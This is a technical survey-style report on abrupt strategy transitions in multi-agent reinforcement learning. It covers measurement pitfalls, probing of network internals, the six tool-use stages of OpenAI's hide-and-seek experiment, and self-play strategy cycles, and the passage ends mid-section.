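# Abrupt strategy changes in multi-agent reinforcement learning and what happens inside the networks

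## What a strategy transition is and how a network is examined while it trains

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents share an environment and learn by trial and error, with or against one another. Researchers have applied it to board games, simulated football, the video-game mode Capture the Flag, and hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. In several of these experiments, the agents played one way for a long time and then switched to another within a small part of training. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case, with as many as six successive strategies in hide-and-seek.

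Each of these agents runs on a neural network, which researchers can save and inspect during training. They can ask whether something inside the network also changes suddenly, and whether that happens before, during or after the change in the agents' play. The answer depends on what counts as sudden and on what inspecting a network can establish.

### Learning against an opponent that also learns

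A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for how good the outcome was. One pass through the task, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a neural network computes the policy and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, to raise the total reward the agent can expect. The random starting conditions of a run are its seed, and runs with different seeds are repetitions of the same experiment. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of training.

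Suppose two agents, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors for a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. While A always plays Rock, B earns most by always playing Paper. A's learning algorithm then gradually replaces some of A's Rock plays with Scissors, which beats Paper. Paper stays B's best reply until A plays Scissors in a third of the games. At that point Paper and Rock both earn B an average of one third per game, and beyond it Rock earns more. B's best reply therefore switches abruptly from Paper to Rock, even though the rules stay the same and A's policy changes smoothly.

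*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the general case, in which an agent's optimal policy is a best response to the other agents' policies, so its task shifts whenever those agents learn. If the opponents do not learn, ordinary single-agent methods are enough. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the sequence of new tasks that agents set one another an autocurriculum. It can be an arms race, in which each side must keep acquiring new skills, or a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the same tasks recur.

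Many of the experiments use self-play, in which an agent's opponents are current or earlier copies of itself, so the opponent is always of a suitable strength. But Leibo and colleagues point out that if training erases an old skill, the newest copy can lose to an older one, and strategies that had died out can return. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of past copies as well as the latest one.

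An agent can switch strategies suddenly even without a changing opponent. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent with no opponent kept to suboptimal policies for long periods and moved between them relatively quickly. A sudden switch in a multi-agent run may therefore occur because the best reply changed abruptly, or because the agent was slow to find a reply that had been the best one for some time.

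### Measuring how sudden a change is

A strategy transition is a qualitative change in how agents play that happens within a small part of total training time. A stage is the period between two transitions. Because "small" is vague, every description of a transition needs to include which behavioural measure changed, what share of training the change took, and how far apart the checkpoints were.

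Reward is often a poor measure of behaviour. When identical copies of an agent play a symmetric game, each side's expected result stays the same however much both improve. Hide-and-seek is not symmetric, but Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders had found their last defence. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked in place.

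A method from research on language models carries over well to measuring the width of a change. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss (prediction error) on individual tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model predicts. The fit gives a midpoint τ and a steepness λ. The width of the change is on the order of 1/λ, and the stretch from 10% to 90% of the change is about 4.4/λ. If the use of a tactic goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 20 million episodes of a 500-million-episode run, the width is 4% of training.

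Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a different rule to date breaks in the training of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. For a measure f and a spacing Δ, they look for the time t that gives the largest value of

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)].

With Δ at 5,000 steps, the test at step 50,000 compares the checkpoints at 45,000, 50,000 and 55,000. Scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.60 would give 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46. This rule finds where a rise starts, whereas τ marks its middle. If researchers date the internal change by one method and the behavioural change by the other, part of the lead or lag they measure will be an artefact.

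No formula can recover how a score changed between checkpoints. If the score is 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.9 at the next, the change may have taken the whole interval or a hundredth of it.

The way results are plotted and scored can also mislead. If a run of a million steps is plotted on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1,000, the last third of the axis covers 90% of training. A skill that grows at a constant rate from step 100,000 to the end will look like a late surge, because half of the rise falls in the final 9% of the axis. A real jump between steps 1,000 and 10,000 will look gradual, because it spreads over a third of the axis despite taking under 1% of training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make the related complaint that most reports of sudden change in language models rely on logarithmic scales of compute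 or steps.

Pass/fail measures make a gradual change look more abrupt. In the simplest case, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score rises smoothly past a threshold and the recorded result flips from 0 to 1. The effect is milder when success requires several things at once. If each of k parts succeeds independently with probability s, all of them succeed with probability s^k, a relation that *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) applies to benchmark answers with several fields. For example, a tactic with ten steps works 11% of the time if each step is 80% reliable, 35% of the time if each is 90% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable. If the reliability of each step rises linearly from 0 to 100% over training, a single step takes 80% of training to go from 10% to 90%, but the whole tactic takes only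 about 20%.

Averaging learning curves usually makes abrupt changes look gradual. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners over 100 blocks of trials. Each learner jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy at a single moment, but the timing varied between learners, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The average curve therefore rose gradually across the session, unlike any individual curve. Aligning the curves at the point where each learner first met a fixed criterion made the jump visible again. This alignment also exaggerates the jump, because the block just before that point cannot contain a passing score. In further simulations, Smith and Ell found this bias negligible for the human learners they studied, whose jump was very large, but it could matter for smaller jumps.

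Averaging over runs can also hide jumps in networks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and found that at many network sizes the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures. As size increased, the mean over seeds rose fairly smoothly while the most common result jumped. The clusters remained when they replaced pass/fail accuracy with a continuous error score. Their horizontal axis is network size, not training time, but in both cases it helps to plot each run, as Baker and colleagues did with their three seeds. Averaging over situations within one run can hide jumps too. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the total loss fell smoothly although most of the individual tokens went through a drop of their own.

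These distortions do not account for every abrupt change. Chen and colleagues still found their breaks when they used continuous measures and when they plotted results against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

### Behaviour, representation and parameters

As an agent trains, its behaviour, its parameters and its internal representations (the patterns of activation that the network produces for given inputs) all change, and these changes are loosely linked.

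*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports how much policies change during training in agents that play Atari video games by estimating the value of every action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. The difference between two policies in a given state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no overlap. In a typical run, one update of the parameters changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, the figure was still around 5%. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates a 10% change would take, and their median guess was 1,000. The percentages may not hold for the hide-and-seek agents, which learn by another method, but they suggest that a raw count of changed actions is a bad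 detector of strategy transitions, since it can be high when nothing of interest is happening.

Internal change can also be slow and narrow. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the same internal features of a language model across 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. The representation shifted smoothly, with most of the change in roughly ten features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports cases in which the components that carry out an algorithm change while the algorithm stays the same. The survey stresses that behaviour and internals need not change together or equally abruptly.

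That leaves three possible orders, and language-model research offers an example of each.

A network may change internally before its behaviour changes. In all three of their BERT runs, Chen and colleagues saw attention heads (components that select which other words to draw on) specialise in grammatical relations shortly before the model's grammatical judgements improved. When they suppressed this specialisation during training, the judgements did not improve, so the improvement depended on it. The internal change can also be gradual and begin long before the behaviour changes. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later, and quite suddenly. Measurements inside such networks show the general solution growing throughout this delay.

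The two changes may happen at the same time. Barez and colleagues cite induction heads, which are components that continue repeated sequences. They form during the same short period of training in which language models get sharply better at using earlier text. Here, "at the same time" can only mean too close together for the saved checkpoints to separate.

The internal change may also come afterwards, as when a network reorganises a skill it already has. An agent might likewise learn a move that works in the most common situations and only later form a representation general enough to cover the rest.

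The choice of measure can make an internal change appear to come before a change in behavior. If the ten parts of the tactic described earlier are ten facts about the position, the reliability with which the network represents each one might rise linearly from 0 to 100% over training. A test for any single fact would then reach 50% halfway through. The tactic needs all ten facts, so it would reach 50% only when each fact is at 93%, which happens 93% of the way through training. The internal signal would lead by more than two fifths of the run, even though the network only improved steadily. Whether such a lead is useful for prediction is a separate question with its own tests.

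### Reading a network with a probe

The commonest tool for measuring a representation is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained on a network's activations. Suppose the question is when a chess network begins to represent whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen. A researcher collects, say, 10,000 positions and labels each one yes or no by the rules of chess. The researcher then feeds every position to one checkpoint of the network and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe predicts the label as

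ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own parameters and g turns its raw output into probabilities. The researcher fits W and b on 8,000 positions and measures accuracy on the other 2,000, which should come from different games so that near-copies do not inflate the score. The network itself stays untouched. Repeating this for each checkpoint gives a curve of accuracy over training, to set beside the curve of behaviour.

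The test positions must stay the same at every checkpoint. When agents change strategy, they also get into different situations, so a probe tested on each checkpoint's own games could improve only because those games had become easier to classify. The probe itself usually needs to be refitted at each checkpoint because the network's internal directions drift during training. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe fitted at one checkpoint performs worse on another.

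A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer, which is 80% if the answer is "no" for 80% of the positions. Another is the probe's accuracy on the network before training, since a probe may extract a good deal of information from a network with random weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a third. They trained probes to name parts of speech from a language model's activations, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary fixed label. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The two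 probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible probe's score is much weaker evidence about the network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always gets the same label in a control task, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The control therefore rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles the task it is meant to check. A control can be designed more closely around the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers were concerned that probes might only be inferring how far along a piece of reasoning was, so they shuffled the labels among states at the same point. In a board game, shuffling labels among positions with the same move number would similarly control for how far the game had progressed.

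Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that the information is present. The chess network receives the whole board as input, so any layer that preserves the board contains enough information, in principle, to work out whether the queen can be captured, regardless of whether later layers use it. The activations may also contain information left over from earlier processing that never affects a move. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

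To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. They can remove the direction w that the probe found, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and check whether the agent plays differently. They can also use activation patching, which copies the relevant part of the activations from one position into another, and check whether the chosen move changes accordingly. A change in play is evidence that the network uses the information, provided the intervention has not damaged something else. If play stays the same, the network may still use the information, because it may also hold it in a second place.

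## Hide-and-seek: six stages of tool use and what the networks kept from each

The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues ran at OpenAI produced an unusually clear record of strategy transitions in behaviour. The evidence about what happened inside the networks is much more limited, and most of it comes from an appendix in which the researchers tried a policy from each stage on new tasks.

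### The game and the training

Two teams of one to three agents, the hiders and the seekers, play in a simulated physical world. The play area contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can move, grab and drag an object in front of it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

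A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation period, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. At every later step, each hider earns 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents lose 10 points if they stray too far outside the play area. The reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps, so tools are worth using only if they help an agent to hide or to see.

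The agents receive the positions and velocities of objects and other agents as numbers, not images, and only for those in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of them. The policy network combines this information and passes it to an LSTM, a layer with a memory state that carries over from one time step to the next. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward is still to come. The learning algorithm uses these predictions to estimate which actions turned out better than expected. The value function does not choose actions, and its input covers the whole environment, including objects the agent cannot see.

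All the agents share one set of policy parameters, and the input identifies each agent's team. Runs with separate parameters for each agent also went through all six stages but needed more episodes. Sharing parameters makes it hard to separate what the hiders and seekers have learned internally, because training on the seekers' experience also changes the hiders' network.

### Six strategies and their timing

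At first, the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build forts. During the preparation period, they push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. Ten million episodes later, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the fort.

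Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. This "box surfing" is possible because agents can push themselves even when not touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it takes the box with it. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes before building their fort.

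The seekers took far longer to discover ramp climbing and box surfing than the hiders took to defend against ramps. Ramps were available from the start, and climbing one was a good counter to a fort as soon as forts became common, but the seekers needed 75 million episodes to discover this. Box surfing was also possible for about 270 million episodes before it appeared. The long stages before these two transitions therefore look like slow searches for a strategy that was already available.

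The dates are approximate. Adding up the intervals puts ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues report that their default model takes 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach that stage. They do not explain the difference. One figure may mark the first signs of ramp defence and the other when it was well established, or the figures may come from different runs. The 22-million-episode difference is more than twice the interval between ramp use and ramp defence.

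### How abrupt the changes were

Baker and colleagues report when each strategy appeared but not how long each transition took. The timing allows a rough estimate for ramp use, because defending against ramps is worthwhile only once seekers use them fairly often. If the defence appeared ten million episodes after ramp use, ramp use must have become common within about that time, which is 2.6% of the 380 million episodes before box surfing. If the two dates for ramp defence mark its beginning and completion, that transition took about 22 million episodes, or 6% of the same period. No such estimate is possible for fort building or the two surfing stages. Box surfing is especially hard to measure because it made boxes move only slightly more.

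Baker and colleagues' three seeds are also too few to show how much the timing varies. Kanitscheider, who had also worked on the original experiment, and Edwards provide better evidence in *AutoDIME* (2022), though from a different version of the game. They used the simpler "quadrant" layout, with one room in a corner, two boxes and one ramp, but enlarged the play area from 6 to 9 metres to make discoveries harder. With ordinary training, all runs soon reached fort building, but only 60% reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence. They therefore used at least eight seeds for each condition.

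In some experimental conditions, the ramp moved less on average because fewer runs had learned to use it. An average across runs can therefore rise gradually even if each run changes abruptly.

### What the reward misses

The hiders' reward rises and falls as the two teams overtake each other. Kanitscheider and Edwards describe it falling as the seekers learn to chase, rising when the hiders build forts, falling when the seekers use ramps, and rising again when the hiders defend against the ramps. The same reward can therefore occur in several stages. A change in reward is also not enough to identify which team has changed, since one team's gain is the other's loss.

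Baker and colleagues think the hiders' reward kept falling after surf defence because teams of one or two hiders often did not have enough time to lock every box. The number of boxes locked during preparation did rise, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, so they were evidently dividing the work.

These counts can distinguish most of the stages. When hiders build forts, they move and lock boxes more during preparation. When seekers use ramps, ramp movement increases after preparation ends and the seekers are free. In Kanitscheider and Edwards's version, hiders defend by dragging the ramp out of reach, so ramp movement increases during preparation.

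In another variant, Baker and colleagues gave the hiders extra reward for eating food while their whole team was out of sight. The amount eaten fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose as the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers began using ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. The researchers could therefore use it to measure how secure the forts were, which they could not do from object movement alone.

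But researchers can choose such a measure only if they already know what they are looking for. OpenAI notes in its account of the project that the total distance an object moves does not show where it went. Chess-style ratings such as Elo can show that a new policy beats an old one, but not whether it uses a new strategy or carries out the old one better.

### Finding changes in behaviour without choosing a measure

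*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that groups similar behaviour without anyone naming the strategies beforehand. It needs only the states and actions from recorded games, not the rewards or the agents' networks.

The method compresses each recorded game τ into a short list of numbers z that describes the behaviour of the whole group, and a further list zᵢ for each agent i. A model then has to predict each agent's actions aᵢ from the state s and the list zᵢ. Training maximises the average over games of

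Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β[Σ KL(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z)) + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))].

The first sum runs over agents and time steps and is high when the model predicts the actions well. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. In each KL term, q is the distribution the model infers from the recorded game, and p is the one it would assign without data from that game. The first KL term ties each agent's description to that of the group, and the second keeps the group descriptions in an orderly space that can contain several clusters. β sets the weight of these two terms. Games with similar agent behavior tend to get descriptions that are close together.

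Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to a simple coordination game to look for changes during training. Two agents each choose between regions A and B, and both earn a reward if each enters a region and at least one chooses A. The dataset contained 20,000 games from 50 training runs, saved at regular intervals. The method found three clusters, which matched the three rewarded combinations.

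In one run, the pair settled on one combination, but in another it switched repeatedly between two clusters. The individual descriptions showed that one agent stuck with its choice while the other kept changing. Such switches need not affect the reward, because an agent whose partner always goes to A earns the same in A and B. The researchers identified these changepoints by tracking the descriptions throughout training.

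Omidshafiei and colleagues ran a more limited test on hide-and-seek, using four of the saved policies that OpenAI had released with stage labels: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games from each, with two hiders and two seekers, and mixed them together without the labels. The resulting clusters corresponded well to OpenAI's labels. This supports the view that the first four stages differ in behaviour, rather than being labels the original researchers imposed on a continuous change. But checkpoints from four different stages could form separate clusters even if the agents had changed gradually between them, so the test does not show how abrupt the transitions were.

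Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, both for the group and for the individual seekers. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest this is because seekers cannot easily reach the hiders during fort building or ramp defence. If so, a seeker that has learned to use ramps can look much like one that never has, because the ramps are out of reach. To find out whether it still has the skill, researchers would have to test its behaviour, for example in a game with a free ramp next to a fort.

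### What determines which stages appear

Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less variety in the environment, keeping the batch size constant. The number of stages depended heavily on the walls:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
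| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With random walls, the agents went through all six stages even when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes. Without walls, they went through four at most. In two of the runs that stopped at two stages, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

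Baker and colleagues conclude that variety helps agents discover tool use, which is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. However, the table does not fully isolate the effect of variety, because removing the walls also makes forts harder to build, since a wall can serve as one side of a fort. A fairer comparison would keep the same walls in every game.

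Larger forts were also harder to learn. In one variant, food kept reappearing at random places within a central square, and the hiders could protect it only by building a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of experience. When they were a fifth as long, learning took 45 billion. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders built a small fort and ignored the food.

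According to Kanitscheider and Edwards, such changes matter because an agent first has to discover by chance that handling an object in a certain way is useful, and that is less likely in a larger space. They tested a remedy in which a second learning agent, the teacher, chose where the boxes and the ramp started. One teacher earned reward when two separately initialised value functions gave different predictions of how well the players would do, a sign that there was still something to learn. This teacher raised the share of runs that reached ramp defence from 25% to 89%, and a teacher that sought out large errors in the value function's predictions raised it to 100%.

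The teachers changed only the starting positions, so the transition must depend heavily on how often the agents encounter situations where they can learn the new skill. If they reach such a situation only by luck, there may be no sign of the transition in the network until they do.

Agents also need a strong enough training signal to learn from such accidents. The batch size is the amount of experience used for one update of the parameters, and Baker and colleagues normally used 64,000 short sequences of ten time steps. Halving the batch size made little difference to how many episodes the agents needed to learn ramp defence. With 16,000 or 8,000 sequences, they did not learn it within the episodes OpenAI allotted. They might have learned it later, so these runs do not prove that small batches rule out the later stages.

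The value function had a similarly large effect. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent itself could see, training never got beyond ramp use on the same computing budget. The policy received the same information in both versions, so the change affected only how well the learning algorithm could judge the policy's actions. A missing stage therefore doesn't prove that the policy network can't represent the strategy.

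### Later versions of the experiment

The best full-scale repetition, by Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) in *SRL*, confirmed the first four stages. They used the same environment settings, policy network and learning settings as the original experiment, but ran them on their own large-scale training system. Their agents progressed from running and chasing to locking boxes, using ramps and locking ramps. The agents reached ramp locking up to five times faster than in the original experiment, and in fewer episodes. Mei and colleagues attribute the saving in episodes partly to the policy learning from more up-to-date experience. The number of episodes before a transition therefore depends partly on the training system. The repetition was not fully independent, because one of the researchers, Yi Wu, had worked on the original study, and it did not extend to box surfing or surf defence.

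Smaller projects give weaker support. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports the same first four stages in the quadrant layout, with two hiders and one seeker. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) replaces the seekers with drones and counts flying through a window as ramp use, so it is a different game for this report's purposes. OpenAI released the environment code, but Mei and colleagues note that its large-scale training system is not public. In May 2024, a user of OpenAI's code repository asked whether anyone could reproduce the training.

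In *AgentGarten* (2026), a recent version of hide-and-seek, the players are pretrained AI models that receive generated images of the world and move by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they review their mistakes and add written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). *AgentGarten* cautions against treating these results as a direct comparison of learning speed, because pretraining had already covered ramps and shelters and the models only had to learn to use them in this world. The results do show that agents can adopt new strategies by adding to their notes, and comparing the network's parameters before and after would not detect such a change.

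### What the network from each stage could do

Baker and colleagues devised five single-agent tests with the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek. For four of these, the transfer tests, they replaced the network's final layer with a new one and then trained the policy on the new task. If the policy learns faster or performs better in the end than a network that starts from random parameters, something it learned in hide-and-seek is useful for the new task.

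Two of the transfer tests involve navigation and memory. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box in one of six rooms, lock it and go back to where it started. In Sequential Lock, it has to lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to get from room to room. The other two involve handling objects. In Construction From Blueprint, the agent places boxes on marked sites, and in Shelter Construction, it builds a shelter around a cylinder.

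The policies trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than new networks on the two navigation tests and on Construction From Blueprint. In Shelter Construction, they reached the same final reward but learned a little more slowly, even though they had practiced building forts.

The researchers then ran the tests on a policy from each of the six stages. Performance on Lock and Return rose steadily from stage to stage, and the stage 6 policy did 20% better than the stage 1 policy. Each new strategy may have improved the network's memory or navigation, but the later policies had also had far more training. Stage 1 ended after about 25 million episodes, whereas stage 6 began after 380 million. If memory improves gradually with practice, it will rise from stage to stage no matter when the transitions occur. Testing several policies from the long stage between ramp defence and box surfing would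 help to separate the two explanations, because training would increase while the strategy stayed the same.

Scores on the object-handling tests had no clear relation to the stages. The policy from stage 1, before any tool use, did about as well as the others. Switching from running to building forts therefore gave the agents no visible advantage in tasks that also involve moving boxes into place.

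The fifth test, Object Counting, gives the most direct view of an internal representation. The agent cannot move, and watches six boxes each go left or right at random and disappear behind walls. Long after the boxes have disappeared, a classifier predicts from the LSTM's memory state how many went left. The researchers froze the policy's parameters and trained only the classifier, so this is in effect a probe. One baseline was a network with frozen random parameters. If each box is equally likely to go either way, a classifier that always answers "three" will be right 31% of the time.

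The stage 1 policy did extremely well at this, much better than the baselines, but the later policies lost the ability. At the end of training, the hide-and-seek policy did slightly worse than one trained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in.

The number of hidden boxes was easier to read from the network's memory before the agents learned to use tools than afterwards. The classifier had a hidden layer of 64 units, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe, but its design was the same for every stage, so its flexibility alone cannot explain the drop. The later networks may have stopped storing the information or stored it in a form that was harder for the classifier to use. They may also have become so specialised in hide-and-seek that they responded poorly to an unfamiliar scene in which boxes move by themselves.

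Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern among the agents trained by exploration alone, where those better at handling objects did worse at counting. They suggest the counting test may depend on something that has little to do with navigation or tool use. The loss of counting is therefore a real change in what the probe could measure, but there is no evidence that it helped cause fort building.

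A different hide-and-seek study also found that better play doesn't always come with a more readable representation. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained hiders that see through a first-person camera, against a seeker that follows fixed rules. They then used a linear classifier on the network's features to tell whether the seeker could see the hider. For the standard hider, the classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 64% for an untrained network. For a faster hider that was also rewarded for staying out of sight, it was right only 63% of the time, compared with 60% for an untrained network, although this hider still escaped capture in 33% of games. For a hider with the same extra reward but normal speed, the classifier was right 95% of the time, yet the hider escaped in only 19% of games. These results are for fully trained hiders, so they don't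 show when the representation developed.

### Are the skills entangled?

Baker and colleagues think the results were mixed because the agents' skills are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". On this view, the network can move boxes precisely, but that skill is so closely tied to the rest of hide-and-seek that further training cannot easily adapt it to other tasks. They suggest that the tests with better results relied on general features of the network, while success on the others would have required reusing whole skills.

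Some evidence supports this. The policies adapted well to changes within the game, and their reward fell only gradually when the researchers increased the number of hiders to between four and six, or ramps to three or four. Their skills were therefore not tied to the exact training conditions, but they helped little with building a shelter outside the game.

Object Counting does not fit the explanation. The agent does not have to reuse any skill in this test, and the researchers only read the policy's memory without fine-tuning it, so a poor result cannot be due to skills that are hard to fine-tune. The distinction between features and skills is also difficult to check, because Baker and colleagues used the results themselves to infer which tests needed features and which needed skills.

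Another possible explanation is the design of the tests. The researchers set the inputs for the preparation period to zero so that the new tasks would have the same format as hide-and-seek. Hiders build their forts during that period. If the network has learned to build only when those inputs indicate that preparation is under way, it may not start building in the tests even though it still has the skill. That would be a specific form of entanglement, easy to check by running the tests with the inputs set as they are during preparation. The new final layer may also have removed part of the skill.

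A more direct test would intervene on the network's activations. Researchers could look for a direction that represents, for example, whether a fort has a gap, then change it and see whether the agent closes the gap without fleeing or searching differently. If they could not alter one behaviour without disturbing the others, that would be evidence of entanglement. The transfer results alone cannot distinguish entanglement from a skill that is too narrow to be useful elsewhere.

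### What happened at the moment of change

One policy per stage is too few to show whether the network changed before, during or after the behaviour did. The ability to count hidden boxes was present in stage 1 and gone by stage 2, but it could have disappeared well before the first forts, while the hiders were learning to build them, or many millions of episodes later. The results also don't show whether the loss was sudden or gradual.

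The only evidence about the transitions themselves is an informal observation by Kanitscheider and Edwards. When a new skill appeared, the value function's predictions changed rapidly in most situations, but the policy's action probabilities often changed substantially only at key moments, such as when an agent picked up a ramp.

This does not mean that the value function changed first. Once seekers can climb into forts, a hider can expect less reward in almost any situation, so the value function has to change even where the hider's best action stays the same. The value function is also a separate network from the policy, and the observation is about its predictions, not its internal representations.

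Researchers could learn more by running the counting test on many closely spaced checkpoints. The four policies that Omidshafiei and colleagues used are not enough for this, because they also come from only one point in each stage. The original training ran at nearly four million episodes an hour, so the interval between ramp use and ramp defence lasted about two and a half hours. Saving the network every 15 minutes would have produced about ten checkpoints in that time.

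## Strategy cycles in self-play, from rock-paper-scissors to StarCraft II

Self-play can lead to an arms race, as in hide-and-seek, or to a strategy cycle, in which each strategy loses to the next and the last loses to the first, so agents return to an earlier strategy. The two look the same over a short stretch of training because in both the agent changes its play and then beats its former self.

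### How a cycle can look like progress

An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by always finding the best reply to its latest version will cycle through the same three strategies. If version 1 plays Rock, version 2 plays Paper, version 3 plays Scissors and version 4 plays Rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a researcher who tests only against the previous version would think the agent keeps improving. But version 3 loses every game to version 1, and version 301 plays the same strategy as version 1.

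DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes an agent that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how agents can forget old skills in self-play. One way to train against past copies of an agent is fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns the best reply to a mixture of all of them. If the agent starts with Rock and keeps its current choice whenever another is equally good, it plays Paper 3 times, Scissors 6 times, Rock 9 times, Paper 12 times and so on. The agent never stops switching, but the pool of past versions approaches one third of each, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

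In this example, each stage lasts longer than the previous one and ends in a complete switch, although the next strategy is never hard to learn. The switches become rarer only because each new version changes the pool less as the pool grows. A long stage alone therefore does not show that the agents were searching for something difficult.

### When the players take small steps

Neural networks do not jump to the best reply. They change in small steps, and the simplest model of this has two players who each choose a number. One player chooses x and tries to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing alone. If both players move at the same moment, each by a step of size h along the slope, the new values are

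x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

When the two are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h², which is 1.01 when h = 0.1. After 100 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of 2.70 and the distance by a factor of 1.64, and the pair (x, y) has circled the equilibrium about 1.6 times. Smaller steps weaken the outward drift but do not stop the circling. With h = 0.01, the pair takes 1,000 steps to circle as far, and the distance grows by only 5%.

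*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) compares this rule with two others. If the players move in turn, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. With extrapolation, each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to move from its original position. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, so with h = 0.1 the distance falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps. So players in the same game can spiral outwards, circle or settle, depending on the learning algorithm.

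### Why regularised learning keeps cycling

Circling is not peculiar to this toy game. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of algorithms known as Follow the Regularised Leader. Each player keeps a running total y of what every action would have earned so far, and plays the mixture

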